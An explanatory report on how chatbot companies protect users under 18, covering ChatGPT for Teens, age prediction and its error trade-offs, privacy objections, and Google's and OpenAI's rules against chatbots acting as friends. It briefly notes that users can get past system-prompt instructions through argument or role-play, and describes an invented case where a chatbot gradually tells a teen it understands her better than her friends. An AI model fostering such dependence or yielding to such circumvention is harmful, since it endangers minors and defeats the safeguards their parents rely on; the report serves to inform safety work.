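# Safeguards for minors using general-purpose AI chatbots: personality limits, bullying rules, and whether platform policies can be trusted

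## How a chatbot is set up for users under 18

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Grok, are AI systems that people can use for many tasks, from homework and translation to personal advice. Companion apps are designed to act as a friend or partner, but the distinction is not always clear, because a teenager can also confide in a homework helper, and a general-purpose chatbot can start acting like a friend even if nobody planned it. Most general-purpose chatbots accept users from the age of 13, and their companies have published extra rules for minors, meaning users under 18. The rules restrict content such as self-harm and sex. Many also set personality limits, which govern how human, intimate or needy the chatbot may seem, and some address bullying or chatbots helping minors hide something dangerous from the adults responsible for them.

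Parents and schools usually read these rules on a website, but the replies a teen sees depend on several separate systems, each of which can fail while the others work.

### Which products admit minors

Of seven widely used chatbots, only Claude bars users under 18, a minimum age set in Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*. ChatGPT's minimum age is 13, and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users under 18 to have a parent or guardian's permission. OpenAI's *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?* advises caution even with children who meet the age requirement, and tells teachers of children under 13 to have an adult operate the chatbot.

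Grok has the same age limit and permission rule, with more warnings. The *Terms of Service* of SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) caution that certain features, or suggestive language from the user, may lead to replies with coarse language, sexual situations or violence. They also make the parent responsible for everything the minor does with the service. They do not cover Grok inside the social network X, which has its own terms. Nobody checks whether permission was given. *Grok by xAI*, a review by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates technology for families, found that sign-up requires only a birthdate, which the user can make up.

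Microsoft lets people use Copilot from age 13, or from an older age in some countries. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, teens may talk to the Meta AI assistant, but Meta has blocked everyone under 18 from using its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities.

Gemini is available to the youngest users. Parents can switch it on for a child under 13 through Family Link, Google's parental-control app, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Google advises parents to tell their child that Gemini is "not a person to confide in".

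Unlike the other chatbots, Snapchat's My AI comes inside a messaging app that teens already use to talk to friends. The app's minimum age is 13, with parental permission required up to 18, according to Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation. In Australia, the national regulator, eSafety, states that under-16s should have had no access to Snapchat since 10 December 2025. Elsewhere, My AI appears in the chat feed next to real friends, according to the Dutch non-profit SOMI's *When AI Becomes Your Child’s Best Friend* (October 2026). A parent can turn it off, and it then answers every message with a note that it is disabled, according to WSVN's *Snapchat to let parents decide*. While it is on, it presents itself as a virtual friend, according to Common Sense Media's *My AI*, whereas most of the other companies now say they want something close to the opposite.

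People disagree about whether teens should have access to chatbots at all. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, argues in Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* that teens who can't find a safe product will use a less safe one. The same report quotes Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, saying that social AI companions are unsafe for children because their makers design them to create attachment. The two positions are compatible if personality limits can keep a general-purpose chatbot from becoming a companion.

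### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It had introduced its first set of parental controls in September 2025, and at the time of the launch it was facing a lawsuit from the family of a 16-year-old who killed himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* reported that the rollout was global and gradual and covered free and paid personal plans.

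The name suggests a separate chatbot, but there isn't one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the product's help page, calls it "the same capable ChatGPT" with extra tools, settings and protections. It is a bundle that OpenAI switches on for an account. The bundle includes:

- stricter behaviour rules for the model, covering both sensitive subjects and personality
- a study mode that gives hints and questions before answers, and reminders that steer a teen there when a request looks like an attempt to skip the homework
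- break reminders, and cues that ChatGPT is an AI
- a warning before some image uploads
- optional parental controls

Teens also see no advertising, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*.

OpenAI automatically applies the bundle of teen protections when a user gives an age between 13 and 17, or when age prediction (an estimate from account data and behaviour) points to someone under 18. Once OpenAI identifies the account holder as an adult, it turns off the teen protections and ends any link to a parent's account, after notifying both account holders. OpenAI acknowledges in its help pages that this could happen too soon. A single wrong estimate can therefore remove most of the bundle at once, which would be harder to do by accident if teens had a separate product.

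### One message, layer by layer

In an invented case, a 14-year-old with a teen account writes at ten in the evening that her friends have left her out of a group chat again, and that ChatGPT is the only one who listens. The reply she gets depends on up to five layers.

**Training** comes first, months before the user types anything. Developers show the model many example conversations with good answers, score its own attempts, and adjust its internal numbers to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, a public document with a section on minors. ConnectSafely's *AI for youth shouldn’t just be powerful, it must be safe* describes that section as an outline of how the models should behave once OpenAI has identified a user as under 18. One of the section's instructions is not to encourage emotional dependence, meaning reliance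 on the chatbot that crowds out other people or is hard to stop.

Training is the only layer that can give the model tact. It can produce a reply that takes the girl's hurt seriously, makes no claim to be her friend and asks whom she could talk to tomorrow, even if no example in the training data matched her situation. But a language model draws each answer from a range of probable ones, so training can make good replies more likely without ruling out an occasional bad one. When teens and adults share a model, the same training also has to support a different way of responding to each group, and the model needs a signal for which one to use.

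A company can set up a chatbot for users under 18 through the **system prompt**, a block of standing instructions that it places before the conversation and that the user does not see. OpenAI's comparison of adult and teen accounts lists "model instructions" for each. The adult instructions balance safety, helpfulness and the user's autonomy. The teen instructions add protection from harmful topics and encouragement to seek support in the real world. OpenAI gives only this summary and does not specify how much of it reaches the model through a system prompt and how much through training.

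A company can rewrite a system prompt in hours, while retraining the model takes far longer. But the model processes the prompt's instructions as text alongside the user's messages, so fifty affectionate messages can weaken their effect. A determined user can also get around the instructions through argument or role-play. OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its post introducing parental controls, acknowledges that the company's guardrails are "not foolproof" against someone trying to get past them.

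**Classifiers** are separate models that label a message or reply, for instance as harassment, so that the system can act on it. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* explains that automated tools scan users' messages and uploads and ChatGPT's replies, and that flagged content usually leads to a warning or a blocked reply. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists blocklists, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. The checks run in real time on text, images and audio, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). Other companies use similar checks. Microsoft checks every message before Copilot responds. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people*, adapted from a speech by a Google vice-president, describes checks from the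 user's input through to the model's output, some of them specific to teens, which trigger either a block or a safer response.

A classifier can stop a reply even when the user has persuaded the main model to write it. But it catches only what its builders taught it to label, and only above a cut-off they chose. Lowering the cut-off stops more harmful material but also blocks a history essay about a massacre. The 14-year-old's message contains no violence, sex or mention of self-harm, and neither would a reply assuring her that the chatbot will always be there for her. Dependence tends to build up over weeks of messages that look harmless one at a time, so this kind of check is poorly suited to catching it. Google lists some added filters for minors that are meant to keep Gemini from claiming to be a person or to have human emotions. It also warns on the same help page that the filters are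 "not perfect", and it applies them to minors who are signed in to their accounts. OpenAI puts its equivalent limits in the Model Spec, so they depend mainly on the model behaving as intended.

**Product features** are ordinary software built around the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) includes break reminders and AI cues in this category, and Axios reported that teens get break reminders more often than adults during long sessions. A timer is more reliable than a model's judgment, but it doesn't affect what the model writes next, and a reminder only encourages a teen to stop. Study mode has similar gaps, since a parent can make it the default for new chats but not for chats inside projects or GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT).

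**Parental controls** are the last layer, and for many teens they will be missing, because somebody has to set them up.

### What a linked parent can do, and what they will hear

To link accounts, either the parent or the teen sends an invitation by phone number or email, and the other has to accept. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, as it stood at the start of December 2026, a parent can link with several teens, but a teen can link with only one parent. Either can end the link at any time. If the teen does, the parent is notified and loses the settings and the alerts. OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, told the Associated Press that the teen product should be safe "even if you don't use parental controls" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*).

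While the accounts are linked, the teen cannot change the settings that the parent manages. The most restrictive setting, Quiet Hours, blocks ChatGPT entirely during times the parent picks, but it is off until a parent turns it on. If the girl's mother had set it to start at nine o'clock, the message at ten would have received no reply, which no other part of the system can guarantee. Study Hours only starts new chats in study mode and does not block access.

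Voice, image generation and saved memories are on by default for teens (though memories are off in some regions), as is permission for OpenAI to train models on their conversations. Memory matters most for a teen who is starting to treat the chatbot as a confidant, because it lets ChatGPT carry personal details from one conversation to the next. Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, does not use young people's past conversations to personalise its answers to them. ChatGPT's "Reduce sensitive content" setting also starts on, and makes it more cautious about content such as gore, risky viral challenges and romantic roleplay. A parent may be able to turn this setting off, but the other teen protections stay on. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* states that the setting "does not create a separate mode".

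When an automated system detects a possible sign that a teen is thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would rather raise some false alarms than stay silent. It has since extended the alerts to signs of disordered eating, also after human review, and to cases where it permanently closes a teen's account over violence. It is gradually adding alerts for when ChatGPT ends a conversation, or OpenAI suspends an account, because of a serious concern about harm to others.

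The alerts are deliberately narrow. A parent learns the type of concern and gets some advice on support, but never sees the conversation. OpenAI cautions that the system does not monitor in real time and may miss things. The eating-disorder alerts cover only the ordinary chat mode, not ChatGPT Work or Codex, the modes for longer tasks and programming. A reasonable argument for this restraint is that a teen who expects a parent to read everything may unlink the account or go elsewhere. The drawback is that the alerts have no category for a teen who is becoming attached to the chatbot, so the 14-year-old's message would almost certainly not trigger one.

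Meta instead shows parents who supervise a teen's account up to ten topics that the teen raised with Meta AI over the past week, but not the messages or replies. A conversation about being left out would probably appear as "Relationships". That label also covers couples, families and "interactions with AI", so a parent could not tell from it whether the teen had asked for advice about a friend or had started to treat the chatbot as a friend.

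### Four things that "policy" can mean

When a company says its policy forbids something, it usually means its *published policy*, which consists of the terms, help pages, launch posts and behaviour rules that anyone can read. Staff and contractors train the chatbot and grade its answers using *internal standards*, unpublished instructions that may be stricter, looser or more detailed than the public text. *Observed behaviour* is what the chatbot does when a real or simulated minor uses it, and finding that out takes testing.

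The fourth meaning is *what happens after a breach*, which depends heavily on who committed it. OpenAI can warn users who break its rules, restrict them or close their accounts, and it hears appeals. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also describes blocking a banned user's other accounts and, where appropriate, referring cases to the police. When the chatbot breaks a rule, the user can report the answer, and the company may then adjust the system. The contract terms offer users little beyond that. OpenAI provides ChatGPT "as is" and, as far as the law allows, caps its liability at the greater of $100 or a year's fees.

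A company can publish a sound rule honestly and still have a chatbot that breaks it. Suppose the rule says the chatbot must not encourage a teen to depend on it, but the company's unpublished grading guide tells contractors to favour answers that are warm and keep the conversation going. On the first evening, a 14-year-old girl gets a good reply, which suggests that she talk to her older sister. After three weeks of nightly conversations with memory switched on, the chatbot writes that it looks forward to their talks and understands her better than her friends do. The published rule forbids that reply, but no classifier has a category for it, and the break reminder appears underneath on schedule. Her mother, whose account is linked, receives no alert because there is no sign of self-harm. The girl has broken no rule either, so the enforcement team has no case to open. The company may never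 find out unless she reports the reply, and she has little reason to do so because she liked it.

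## How companies decide which users are minors

Teen protections take effect only if the system treats the user as a minor. If the 14-year-old in the earlier example had signed up with an adult's birth date and OpenAI had not noticed, ChatGPT would have answered her under its adult instructions. Ortutay (2026) likewise argues in *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI* that protections on Instagram and Facebook are of little use if Meta can't tell which users are children.

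### From a typed birthday to a passport

Age assurance covers any way of establishing a user's age. The simplest is to ask for a birth date, which works for teens who answer honestly. Gemini, for example, automatically gives its teen version to personal accounts set up for ages 13 to 17, according to Common Sense Media. A teen who enters an earlier birth year gets the adult version unless another method detects the false date.

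Age prediction requires no action from the user and can continue long after sign-up. However, it produces a probability rather than an age, and it has little data to work with when an account is new.

Face estimation needs a selfie or a short video. The gaming site Roblox, which requires one from users who want to chat, says its system can get within one or two years for people aged about 5 to 25. That is enough to tell a 12-year-old from an adult, but a 17-year-old could easily come out as 18 or 19. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, has said that an estimate of 15 to 19 is useless to a platform that has to know whether someone is 18, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. Users with estimates like that may then have to show an identity document, which gives an exact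 birth date. But many teenagers don't have one to hand, and their parents often keep the passport.

With a parent-managed account, such as a child's account in Google's Family Link, the parent provides the child's age, so the company doesn't have to estimate it. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes extending this idea to whole devices. A parent would set a "child flag" once, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for it. Meta wants app stores to verify ages instead. Google, which runs an app store, objects that this would miss desktop computers and devices that families share. All of these schemes fail when a teen uses a device that no adult has set up.

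### How ChatGPT predicts an age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026 and planned to extend it to the EU some weeks later. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, usage patterns over time, and the age the user gave. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI does not disclose how much each signal counts.

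A model estimates the user's age from these signals, and its estimate can override an adult birth date. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident or lacks information, but it has not said how unsure the system must be before that happens. This threshold matters most for new accounts. There is reason to doubt that the default is very cautious, since the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers tried to trigger age prediction and failed.

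When OpenAI moves an account into ChatGPT for Teens based on an age estimate, it emails the user and prompts them to verify their age. This can happen to someone who has used the adult version for months, because the estimates change over time.

An adult misclassified as a minor can appeal through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives a birth date or an age estimate, not the images. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account. This spares adults a second appeal, but it also means that if a minor passes Persona's check as an adult, no later prediction will correct the mistake.

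In January OpenAI promised that adults misclassified as minors would "always" have a fast and simple way to restore full access. But according to its help page, only adults reclassified by an updated prediction can verify their age at any time. For others, availability varies by account. Some adults don't want to verify at all. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users stuck in teen mode who consider the check an invasion of privacy.

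A parent can find out which version of ChatGPT a teen is getting by checking the account settings, which show whether OpenAI treats the user as under 18.

### Google and Meta have more to go on

Google has used age estimation in Europe since 2020, and its default there appears stricter than ChatGPT's. Kroeber-Riel (2025) writes in *A conversation on smarter and safer age assurance for Europe* that Google applies baseline protections until it is confident that the user is an adult. When a user claims to be 18 or older, Google runs its age-estimation model and adds further protections if the model can't confirm the claim. Users who want mature content can then verify their age with a selfie, an ID or a credit card.

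In the United States, Google began estimating users' ages with a small group in summer 2025. In *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*, Brooks (2025) says Google uses signals such as what people search for and which categories of video they watch on YouTube. Brooks lists changes to YouTube, Maps, advertising and the app store for users under 18 but doesn't mention Gemini, so parents can't tell from the announcement whether the estimate also controls the chatbot.

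Meta blocks its AI characters for everyone who has given a teen's birthday and for self-declared adults whom its age prediction identifies as likely teens, according to Mosseri and Wang's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). Meta has unusually rich evidence for these predictions because it can draw on posts about birthdays and school, who a user's friends are, and when the user logs in. To find children under 13, it also looks for visual signs of age in photos and videos, according to its *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026). In a July 2026 correction, Meta stated that this technique does not use biometric data.

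Appeals at Meta have been easier in one respect, because people whom its system suspected of being teens could change their settings back to an adult account, according to Engadget's *Meta is using its AI age-detection tech to shuffle more young users*. This is convenient for adults, but teens could use it too unless Meta checks the change. Meta does require an ID or a facial age estimate from anyone who tries to change their birthday from under 18 to over 18.

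ChatGPT lacks much of this supporting evidence. Vaishnavi J, a former head of youth policy at Meta, argues that ChatGPT uses age prediction as its first check, whereas most other platforms use it to back up other checks (Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*).

### What is known about the errors

None of the announcements from OpenAI, Google and Meta gives an error rate. When ChatGPT for Teens launched in August 2026, OpenAI had still not said how accurate its age prediction was, as The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* noted.

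In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* pairs the rate with a figure of roughly 100 million underage users a week, which would mean about 12 million minors treated as adults. The true number was probably lower, because teens who give their real age at sign-up get the protections anyway. The 12% figure is also old, and OpenAI says it keeps refining the system. Nobody has reported how many adults it wrongly flagged as minors.

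In August 2026, Meta settled claims by US state attorneys general that Instagram and Facebook had harmed children's mental health. The settlement caps the share of teens whom Meta may mistake for adults.

| Method | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought from a vendor, within one year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own, within one year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own, within two years | 5% | 10% |

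These are upper limits, so they don't measure how well Meta does today. They also leave out teens who cheat the check, so the share who get through could be higher. An accredited outside tester must examine each method every year. A New York rule that takes effect in January 2027 sets its own limits, from 0.1% for the youngest children to 15% at age 17. The two sets aren't directly comparable because New York counts inconclusive results differently.

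The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a US digital-rights group, points out that the Meta settlement lets the company misclassify any number of adults as minors as long as it offers them an appeal.

### Why fewer missed teens means more restricted adults

A hypothetical chatbot has 1,000,000 accounts, 100,000 of which belong to minors. Its age prediction misses 10% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors.

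The system catches 90,000 minors but misses 10,000, leaving them unprotected. It also mistakes 5% of the 900,000 adults for minors and restricts those 45,000 accounts. Adults therefore hold a third of the 135,000 accounts it flags.

The company can change these numbers without improving the model. The model scores how likely each account is to belong to a minor, and the company chooses the threshold above which teen protections switch on. The table adds two other thresholds, also with invented error rates.

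| Threshold | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20,000 (20%) | 18,000 (2%) | 18% |
| Middle | 10,000 (10%) | 45,000 (5%) | 33% |
| Low | 5,000 (5%) | 108,000 (12%) | 53% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle protects 10,000 more minors and restricts 27,000 more adults, about three adults per minor. Lowering it from middle to low protects only 5,000 more minors and restricts another 63,000 adults, nearly 13 per minor. This ratio rises because the minors still undetected have accounts that look most like an adult's. To miss fewer minors and also restrict fewer adults, the company needs better evidence, which usually means collecting more data or asking for a face scan or an identity document.

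The share of users who are minors matters too. If only 20,000 of the million accounts belonged to minors, and the error rates were the original ones, adults would make up 73% of everyone flagged.

A single error rate is weak evidence that an age-detection system works well, because a company could miss no minors by flagging every user. Parents and lawmakers need both the share of minors the system misses and the share of adults it wrongly flags, measured at the threshold the company uses and preferably broken down by age, since missing a 13-year-old is worse than missing someone who turns 18 next month.

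### The privacy objection

In the example, 45,000 adults would have to choose between using the teen version and sending a selfie or an ID to a company they may never have heard of. So even a system designed to avoid checking everyone's identity still leads to many identity checks.

The most concrete objection is that the data can leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that a breach at an outside vendor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. The vendor used the photos to review age-related appeals, as Persona does for OpenAI. Deleting images within seven days reduces this risk but can't remove it.

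Age checks also affect what people feel free to ask. Someone may ask a chatbot about sexuality, an illness or a violent partner precisely because no one knows who is asking. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Fortune (2026), warned that the Meta settlement would subject all users to "invasive age assurance" and limit all children's access regardless of their individual needs. Age checks also burden some groups more than others. Bhatia wrote that face estimation is more likely to misclassify people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people with disabilities that affect their appearance, and those without suitable documents then struggle to correct the error.

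Age prediction does not require a document, but it still intrudes on privacy because it analyses users' behaviour. Nina Kolleck, a professor at Potsdam University, told the German broadcaster DW that Meta would need "extensive" data profiles to find underage users. ChatGPT's signals include conversation topics, which can be far more private than a list of liked posts. OpenAI lets users with access to verification opt out of prediction by verifying their age with Persona, but this also intrudes on their privacy.

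The industry's main reply to critics is that they assume badly designed systems. Responding to a joint statement by more than 400 academics, AVPA (2026), the trade body for companies that sell age checks, argues that a "double-blind" design can confirm that someone is over 18 without revealing who they are or letting anyone track them across services. It adds that offering several methods protects people whom one method fails, and that age checks, like age limits on alcohol, are meant to reduce harm rather than stop every minor.

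I expect a double-blind check to relieve much of the worry about surveillance where a company uses one. OpenAI's arrangement would relieve it only partly, because the ID stays with Persona but OpenAI can still receive the birth date. AVPA defends age prediction on the grounds that it generally relies on data users have already provided. That is less convincing, because people don't agree to let a chatbot work out their age just by asking it for advice.

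Some critics want better rules for age checks rather than none. In March 2026, three advocacy groups, including the child-safety group Fairplay, asked the US Federal Trade Commission for stronger privacy standards, according to EPIC's *FTC Should Develop Privacy-Protective Age Assurance Standards, Leading Orgs Say* (2026).

### Treating everyone as a teen until shown otherwise

A company can also apply teen protections to everyone it has not found to be an adult. Google's baseline in Europe works roughly this way. Under the Meta settlement, new users whose age Meta hasn't assessed after 14 days get broadly the same treatment as teens, even if they say they are adults.

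The argument for treating users as minors by default is that mistaking an adult for a minor does less harm than the reverse. The adult loses some content and features and can appeal, while a missed minor may lose every protection without knowing it and has little reason to complain. The default also covers new accounts from the first day, and it gives the company a commercial reason to improve its age checks, because poor checks inconvenience its adult customers.

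The drawback is that adults who can't or won't prove their age stay restricted. In the invented example, all 900,000 adults would start out restricted, and anyone whose account data didn't establish that they were an adult would have to show a face or a document to lift the restrictions. Kroeber-Riel argues against universal ID checks, warning that they could create a false sense of security and let companies neglect the safeguards themselves.

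The case for limiting a protection to minors depends on how much adults would lose if it applied to them too. Blocking violent fiction or frank talk about sex deprives adults of something substantial. Most adults would lose much less if a chatbot stopped claiming to have feelings or calling itself their friend, although some want a chatbot that does these things. A company could apply those personality limits to every user without knowing anyone's age. OpenAI instead reserves its stricter limits for accounts it treats as belonging to minors.

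## What the published rules say about acting as a friend or confidant

A company's personality limits apply once it treats an account as a minor's. Google and OpenAI have each published their limits more than once, and the versions differ slightly. These differences determine what a chatbot may answer when a teen calls it a friend.

### Google's persona protections

Google calls its limits on how Gemini presents itself to minors "persona protections". *An update on our mental health work*, a 7 April post by two Google executives (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026), describes two of them. One aims to stop Gemini from acting like a companion and includes guardrails against claiming to be human or to have human attributes. The other aims to prevent emotional dependence by avoiding language that "simulates intimacy or expresses needs". The post presents both protections as already in place.

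The rule on needs is the most concrete of these. A chatbot that tells a teen it missed her, or that it gets lonely when she logs off, makes leaving feel unkind. Anyone can recognise such a statement without knowing whether the teen has become dependent.

Google had described its persona protections twice earlier in the year, with a different list each time. In February, Google's *The world's information, safely explored* (2026) called them mandatory for younger users and listed "relational statements", role-playing content and explicit claims of sentience. In March, the roadmap that Google adapted from a vice-president's speech again listed explicit claims of sentience, and added simulated romantic relationships, flirtatious innuendo and role-play as harmful characters, real or fictional. It explained that younger users are especially vulnerable to forming strong emotional connections with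 AI.

These texts don't make clear whether Gemini will refuse every kind of role-play, as the February wording suggests, or only harmful characters. Google also doesn't define a relational statement in any of them. "I'm your friend" must be one, and "I can help with that" presumably isn't, but it's unclear whether "I enjoyed our chat" counts. The word "explicit" leaves another gap, because a chatbot that writes that it was thinking about a teen all day hasn't explicitly claimed to be sentient, although the April rule on human attributes would probably cover it.

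Google's advice to parents of children under 13 goes further than any of its rules for the chatbot. On its help page, Google tells parents that a child should not treat Gemini as a friend or use it to discuss "personal problems or secrets". This advice restricts what the child does, and Google does not promise on the page that Gemini will decline such a conversation. It also warns that Gemini's replies can sometimes seem overly encouraging or supportive.

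### OpenAI's Under-18 Principles

OpenAI had a rule about the model's relationships with users of all ages before it had one for teens. The section "Respect real-world ties" in the 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars the model from any relationship that undermines a person's capacity or desire for human ones. The model also may not initiate flirting or greater emotional closeness. OpenAI gave this section "root" authority, the highest level, which neither users nor outside developers can override.

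OpenAI also wants to avoid "emotional reliance," which, according to Search Engine Journal, is its term for signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life.

The Under-18 Principles followed on 18 December 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments:

- the safety of teens outranks OpenAI's other goals when they conflict
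- ChatGPT should promote real-world support, pointing teens to people they know offline and to "trusted resources"
- it should treat them as teenagers, without talking down to them or handling them like adults
- it should make clear what they can expect from it

Of the four commitments in this list, only safety has a rank. The other three can conflict, for instance when a 16-year-old wants to talk something through and would find another suggestion to see a counsellor condescending. OpenAI showed a draft to the American Psychological Association, whose chief executive, Arthur Evans, said that young people might benefit from AI tools if they balance their use with human interaction.

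The December announcement named romantic and sexualised role-play as an area for extra care, but it did not mention a chatbot that calls itself a friend or claims to have feelings. OpenAI addressed both in August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens and updated the principles. The Youth AI Safety Institute quotes the new passages in its assessment of the product. The model "should take extra care not to initiate relational framing", which means language that puts the chatbot in a personal relationship with the user, such as proactively calling itself the user's friend or suggesting that it has personal feelings for them. It should not claim to be conscious or sentient, or imply through physical behaviour or presence that it has a body. It also should not take part in first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when the role-play is not graphic or explicit.

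OpenAI's announcement of the launch is stricter than these passages. In it, OpenAI ruled out romantic language and any encouragement of emotional dependence, and said ChatGPT should not "imply that it has feelings or consciousness". That wording is broader than the quoted passages, which forbid claiming consciousness but not implying it, and mention only feelings for the teen. Most parents will see only the announcement, but OpenAI trains its models towards the Model Spec, so where the two differ, the Spec is probably the better guide to what ChatGPT will do.

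The word "initiate" creates a larger gap, because it leaves open what the model may do once a teen has brought up friendship herself. OpenAI had used broader wording in May, when it was advising European lawmakers. Its *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) argues that systems should avoid "initiating, reinforcing, or escalating" human-like behaviour that may mislead children into seeing the AI as conscious, a friend or a romantic partner. A chatbot that agrees when a teen calls it her friend is reinforcing that idea, even though it didn't introduce it, so on this point OpenAI recommended a stricter standard to lawmakers than the August passages set. The blueprint is looser in another respect, since it objects to systems built to encourage emotional overreliance "intentionally", which would excuse a company whose chatbot does so by accident.

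OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) discusses the Under-18 Principles together with its hard rules, which users can't override, so a teen should not be able to switch them off by asking. The post describes the Spec as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of how the models behave. It gives several reasons why models fall short: training may lag behind a new rule, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can't cover every situation. A parent can therefore use the Spec to judge whether a reply departed from what OpenAI intends, but not to predict what the chatbot will say next.

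### Statements, roles and effects

Some of these rules are much easier to check than others. A single reply can show that a chatbot broke a ban on a statement, such as claiming to be human. Showing that it took on a forbidden role, such as companion, usually requires a longer conversation and some judgment about where friendliness ends. A ban on an effect, such as emotional dependence, is the hardest to check because it requires evidence from the teen's life, including whether she sees her friends less or has tried and failed to stop using the chatbot.

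| Subject | Google, for minors | OpenAI, for teens | What the rule bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being human | No claiming to be human or to have human attributes | No pretending to be human (a 2025 rule for all users) | Statement |
| Consciousness | No explicit claims of sentience | No claims of consciousness or sentience; the announcement adds implying consciousness | Statement |
| Feelings | Filters against claiming human emotions | No suggesting personal feelings for the teen; the announcement adds implying any feelings | Statement |
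| Needs | No language that expresses needs | Covered only by the wording on feelings | Statement |
| A body | Covered only by "human attributes" | No implied physical behaviour or presence | Statement |
| Friendship | No acting like a companion; no "relational statements" | Extra care not to *initiate* relational framing | Role (companion) and statement |
| Romance | No simulated romantic relationships or flirtatious innuendo | No romantic language | Role (Google) and statement |
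| Role-play | No harmful characters; in February, no "role-playing content" | No first-person sexual or violent role-play | Role |
| Dependence | Protections intended to prevent it | No encouraging it | Effect |

The two companies word the last rule differently. Google states the effect it wants to prevent and lists kinds of language to avoid, which gives a reviewer something to look for. OpenAI bans *encouraging* dependence, which directs attention to the chatbot's replies, but someone still has to decide which replies encourage it. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2026) notes that no standardised method exists for evaluating the tension between reinforcing attachment and keeping appropriate boundaries. Its test labels features of each reply, such as placing the AI above human alternatives or recommending human support. Such labels make a rule on dependence easier to apply, but a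 chatbot could avoid every suspect phrase and still become the only one a teen confides in.

*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) reports five limits for under-18s that the experts and other participants in its project consistently treated as non-negotiable. Three resemble the rules in the table: no romance, no exclusivity or over-reliance, and no ambiguity about being a machine. The other two, which the rules could also cover, are no constant agreement in place of honest feedback and no "engagement traps", meaning language or design that discourages a teen from leaving.

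OpenAI addresses both only in rules that apply to all users. The 2025 Spec tells the model not to flatter people or agree with them all the time, and OpenAI says it does not intend to optimise replies to keep users on the site when that doesn't benefit them. But the same Spec tells the model not to wrap up a conversation until the user signals that they are finished. That is polite to an adult using the model for work, but with a 14-year-old at midnight it comes close to the behaviour that the project wanted to rule out.

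The measures described earlier for Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXSI affect closeness less directly. Meta's block on AI characters could do more than a wording rule, because a teen can't become attached to a character she can't open, but it doesn't cover the ordinary Meta AI assistant. Microsoft limits how Copilot is personalised, so what a teen confided earlier has less influence on later replies. SpaceXSI's terms mainly set out who is responsible. A parent can't tell from these three measures alone whether any of the assistants may call itself a teen's friend.

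### "What's your favourite colour?"

A language model doesn't see colours, so any favourite it names is made up. Google's rule on human attributes seems to forbid naming one, if having tastes counts as a human attribute. The filters on Google's help page target claims to be a person or to have human emotions, so they may not cover a colour preference, which is barely an emotion. The August passages from OpenAI's Spec permit naming a favourite, since doing so doesn't claim feelings for the teen, a body or consciousness. OpenAI's announcement arguably doesn't permit it, because liking a colour implies some feeling.

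In a test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT for Teens answered one question with "Probably deep blue" and a blue heart. The institute lists simulated preferences and feelings among the most common failures in that part of its testing.

One invented colour seems unlikely to hurt anybody, and a flat denial has its own drawbacks. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a sad user asks how the chatbot is doing. OpenAI marks down a reply that pretends to feel low as well. It also marks down a reply that says a language model has no feelings, calling it neither natural nor empathetic. In the approved reply, the chatbot says it is "chugging along as always" and then asks about the user.

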